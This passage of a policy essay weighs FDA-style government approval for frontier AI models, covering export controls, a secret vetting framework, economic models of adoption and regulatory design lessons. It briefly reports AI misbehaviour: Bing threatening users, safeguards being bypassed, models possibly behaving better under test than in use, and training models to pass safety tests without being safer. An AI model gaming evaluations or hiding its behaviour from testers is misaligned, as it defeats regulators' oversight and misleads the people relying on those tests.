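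The Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a model without any such law. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of Amodei's company, Anthropic. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The trigger was apparently an Amazon report about a way around the safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The models returned on 1 July.

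OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The center often criticizes the administration, but Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches the same conclusion.

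The legal basis is doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law is a strained fit, partly because it covers the release of existing technology, while a model's future answers do not exist yet. The administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have put trained models on the control list.

In July an outgoing White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The administration finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. It planned to exempt open models, which anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The group Protect Democracy sued in September for the text and its legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's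 secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The case against approval

Even a short review can use up much of an AI model's life, because models go out of date quickly. If a company replaces its model every year, a 30-day review takes 8% of that time and a 90-day review takes 25%. For a drug with 12 years of protected sales, 90 days is 2%. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 months that a model lasts with the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug. That comparison is misleading, because most of those years go on research and trials, and the FDA's own review takes about ten months.

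These percentages overstate users' losses, because users still have the previous model during a delay. If the old model is worth $100 a month to someone and the new one $150, a month's delay costs that person $50. A patient with no other treatment loses the whole benefit of a delayed drug. The essay argues in reply that a delayed model could slow progress across the entire economy. That is possible, though a rule covering only release would let the developer keep using the model for its own research.

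Requiring approval could also protect large companies from competition, as the study of reclassified medical devices suggests. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed its AI framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published.

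The size of this advantage depends on which models need approval. Suppose testing costs $20 million. That adds 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but a start-up that spends $1 million adapting an existing model could not afford the testing.

Rules may also tighten after an accident and stay tight, as they did for reactors after Three Mile Island. The supersonic ban lasted more than fifty years. Late rule changes are especially expensive. The June export controls changed the rules for Anthropic after it had finished and released its models, and the owner of the Shoreham reactor had a more extreme version of the same problem.

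Some of the evidence that opponents cite is weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) blames the FDA for approving about as many drugs as it did ten years ago, while the number in testing has risen from around 11,000 to more than 14,000. But more drugs in testing need not lead to more approvals if many are early in development or don't work.

### The case for approval

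Customers' caution gives AI developers less reason to be careful than it gives drug companies. A patient who takes a new drug accepts a risk in return for a possible benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the AI model that helped to cause it.

Some AI harms would also be impossible to reverse. Merck could withdraw Vioxx, regulators could ground the 737 MAX, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a thief has copied. This makes the proposed exemption for open models hard to justify on safety grounds, unless the exempt models are much less capable than those under review.

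Lawsuits cannot fully replace prevention when the harm is large enough. At the usual official value of $10 million per life, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would do about $1 trillion of harm. If the company responsible could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, the threat of damages would reflect only a tenth of the harm.

According to AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, regulators also have the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company needs their permission to earn anything from it. Companies' record after approval supports this. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

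*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments wait for clear evidence of harm before regulating, much of that evidence may never appear. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but published no report on what had gone wrong.

The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded. If each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A short record without disasters is therefore weak evidence of safety. However, this argument supports mandatory testing and reporting more directly than a government veto.

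### Where approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes approval workable for drugs and whether AI has the same features. They take no position on whether drug approval does more good than harm.

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But customers can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it act on its own. Requiring approval for every change would give the regulator far too many applications, but if no change needed approval, an approved model could become dangerous without further review. A threshold based on computing power identifies the largest models but misses modifications that use little of it.

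Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. A laboratory could test an AI model thousands of times in an afternoon, but those tests would reveal rare dangers as reliably as a large drug trial only if they were a random sample of how people would later use the model. They are unlikely to be, because attackers search for requests that testers missed.

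Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that an advanced model might behave better during tests than in use.

Thieves could steal a dangerous AI model before its release, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. A regulator might therefore need to approve a model's training as well as its release, and would have to decide on the training before anyone could test the finished model. Nuclear regulators faced a similar difficulty when they issued construction permits for preliminary designs, but they could calculate how a reactor should behave. Developers find it much harder to predict what a new model will be able to do.

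Other features of AI make approval more practical. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and the owners of large data centres could detect the computing power they use. Cheaper training methods or foreign developers could make approval harder to enforce.

Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with lighter rules could eventually make approval workable for AI. The first American drug law, in 1906, let the government remove medicines only after they went on sale, and the requirements to prove safety and effectiveness came decades later. AI regulation could likewise start with registration and reporting, although a catastrophe might happen before regulators had learned enough.

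The AI Now Institute's experts thought approval would suit particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models. A hospital can test a system that reads X-rays on a defined group of patients, much as it would test a medical device. Amodei's proposal would test general-purpose models for only four dangers. This makes the task manageable, but the government could not block a model for any other danger.

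### Should adoption be slow?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) modelled this decision in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one but may be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some industries may be unable to return to the old technology after a disaster.

In a simplified version, *μ*₀ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and *h* is the chance that a real danger reveals itself in any one year. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability of danger falls to

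*μₜ* = *μ*₀(1 − *h*)ᵗ / [1 − *μ*₀ + *μ*₀(1 − *h*)ᵗ].

An industry should use the technology when

*b* > *μₜ* × *h* × *D*,

where *b* is its gain from using the technology for a year and *D* is the lasting damage if the danger appears while it is doing so.

Suppose *μ*₀ and *h* are both 20%. An industry whose possible damage is 10 times its yearly gain should start at once, because the expected loss is 0.4 times the gain (0.2 × 0.2 × 10). The industry should wait four years if the damage is 50 times the gain, and eleven years if the damage is 200 times the gain. The best policy is therefore gradual adoption that starts with the safest uses.

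Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technological progress can justify slower adoption. If the damage grows with the technology's power and lasts for years, rapid progress makes a future disaster worse without increasing today's benefit. In their model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they do not pay for all the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally does not solve this, because some uses are much riskier than others.

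Joshua Gans (2024) reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He pointed out that society may learn about harms only by using the technology, in which case it learns very little by waiting. If the technology is adopted in only a tenth of its possible uses, and *h* falls proportionally from 20% to 2%, ten years without a disaster reduce the probability of danger from 20% to 17%. With *h* at 20%, the same ten years reduce it to less than 3%. Gans found that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

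The evidence on stents and torcetrapib suggests that use alone often reveals little about whether a product works or is safe. Some AI failures are easier to see, such as a system deleting files. Limited release with careful monitoring could combine the two approaches if a failure at that stage would be small and reversible. Nobody has reliable values of *μ*₀, *h* or *D* for advanced AI, so regulators cannot use either model to work out how long to wait.

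### Which design lessons have good evidence?

None of the studies below examined AI, so applying their findings to it relies on analogy. The evidence is also much stronger for some lessons than for others, even in the fields where it was collected.

| Lesson | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a result | Sulphur scrubbers after 1990 | Before-and-after study |
| Publish requirements | Device reviews after new FDA guidance | Before-and-after study |
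| Set deadlines | Drug reviews after 1992 | Before-and-after study |
| Relax rules for mature products | Reclassified medical devices | Difference-in-differences |
| Use independent evaluators | Auditors of Indian factories | Randomised experiment |
| Give rules an expiry date | The supersonic ban | Case history |

A rule that specifies a result works only if regulators can measure that result, which is harder for AI safety than for sulphur emissions. A developer could train an AI model to pass a safety test without making it safer in general. Limiting computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would repeat the mistake of the supersonic speed limit, since a developer would gain nothing by making a large model safer. Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to test.

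The evidence for publishing requirements is stronger, and comes from studies of FDA guidance on devices and of the agency's early advice to drug companies. The secret AI framework therefore looks like a mistake even to someone who wants strict rules. The government could publish the pass mark, the procedure and its reasons while keeping the test questions secret, as examiners do. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but considers the present system worse in some ways, because it doesn't give public reasons or a proper right of appeal.

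Deadlines for drug reviews worked when the FDA also received money to hire reviewers, so the evidence does not show that deadlines would work without more staff. A deadline also needs a default rule for what happens when it passes, like the one that lets human drug trials start unless the FDA objects. The AI order limits the government's access to 30 days but does not specify what happens if officials still have concerns. Automatic release would prevent endless delay, but it would be a dangerous default for a model that nobody could withdraw after release.

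The evidence for relaxing rules on mature products comes from devices that doctors had used for decades. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so regulators would have to judge levels of capability rather than individual models. If several generations of models had operated safely at one level, new models at that level might need less testing. The FAA did something similar when it relaxed its rules for twin-engine airliners.

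The reliability of independent evaluators depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. At a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

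This is good causal evidence against letting AI developers choose their own evaluators, although it is easier to check a pollution reading than a judgement about AI risk. The failures at Boeing and at the breast-implant maker PIP support the same conclusion. Amodei would allow private evaluators if the government authorised and inspected them, but that may not be enough if developers can still choose the most lenient one.

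The case for expiry dates is the most speculative. Congress might have reconsidered the supersonic ban much sooner if it had needed regular renewal. The law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies expires every five years, and Congress has often changed the agency's procedures when renewing it. But frequent changes to reactor rules caused expensive delays. An AI rule that had to be renewed every year could create similar uncertainty, while one that lasted ten years could still be in force after the technology it was written for had become obsolete.

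### Stricter rules for AI and faster approval for medicines

Amodei wants stronger regulation of AI but fears that drug regulators will delay the medicines it helps to discover. He argues that AI could create unfamiliar dangers faster than governments can respond. Medical regulators have long experience, but he expects AI to lead to better drugs, and more of them than these regulators can handle.

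He came to favour binding rules for AI after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find weaknesses in software. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the risks were too unclear for lawmakers to target, so Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it can afford tests that a new competitor might not, and it could also profit if drug companies used more AI. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, such as its threshold and choice of evaluators, but it does not show that the dangers are not real.

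The combination could also be called inconsistent. If regulators with a century of experience are too cautious about drugs, they could make worse mistakes with AI, which they understand less. Amodei can reply that the two errors have different consequences. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it, while a dangerous AI model could harm millions of people who never used it.

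His case for trusting new medicines is weaker. He expects AI to create entirely new types of therapy, and regulators would have the least experience with those. The smaller trials he expects could also miss rare but fatal side effects.

The risk of irreversible harm to other people is a better basis for requiring strict approval than whether a product is AI or a medicine. For example, a therapy based on a virus that could spread between patients would need more caution than an AI system that schedules hospital appointments.
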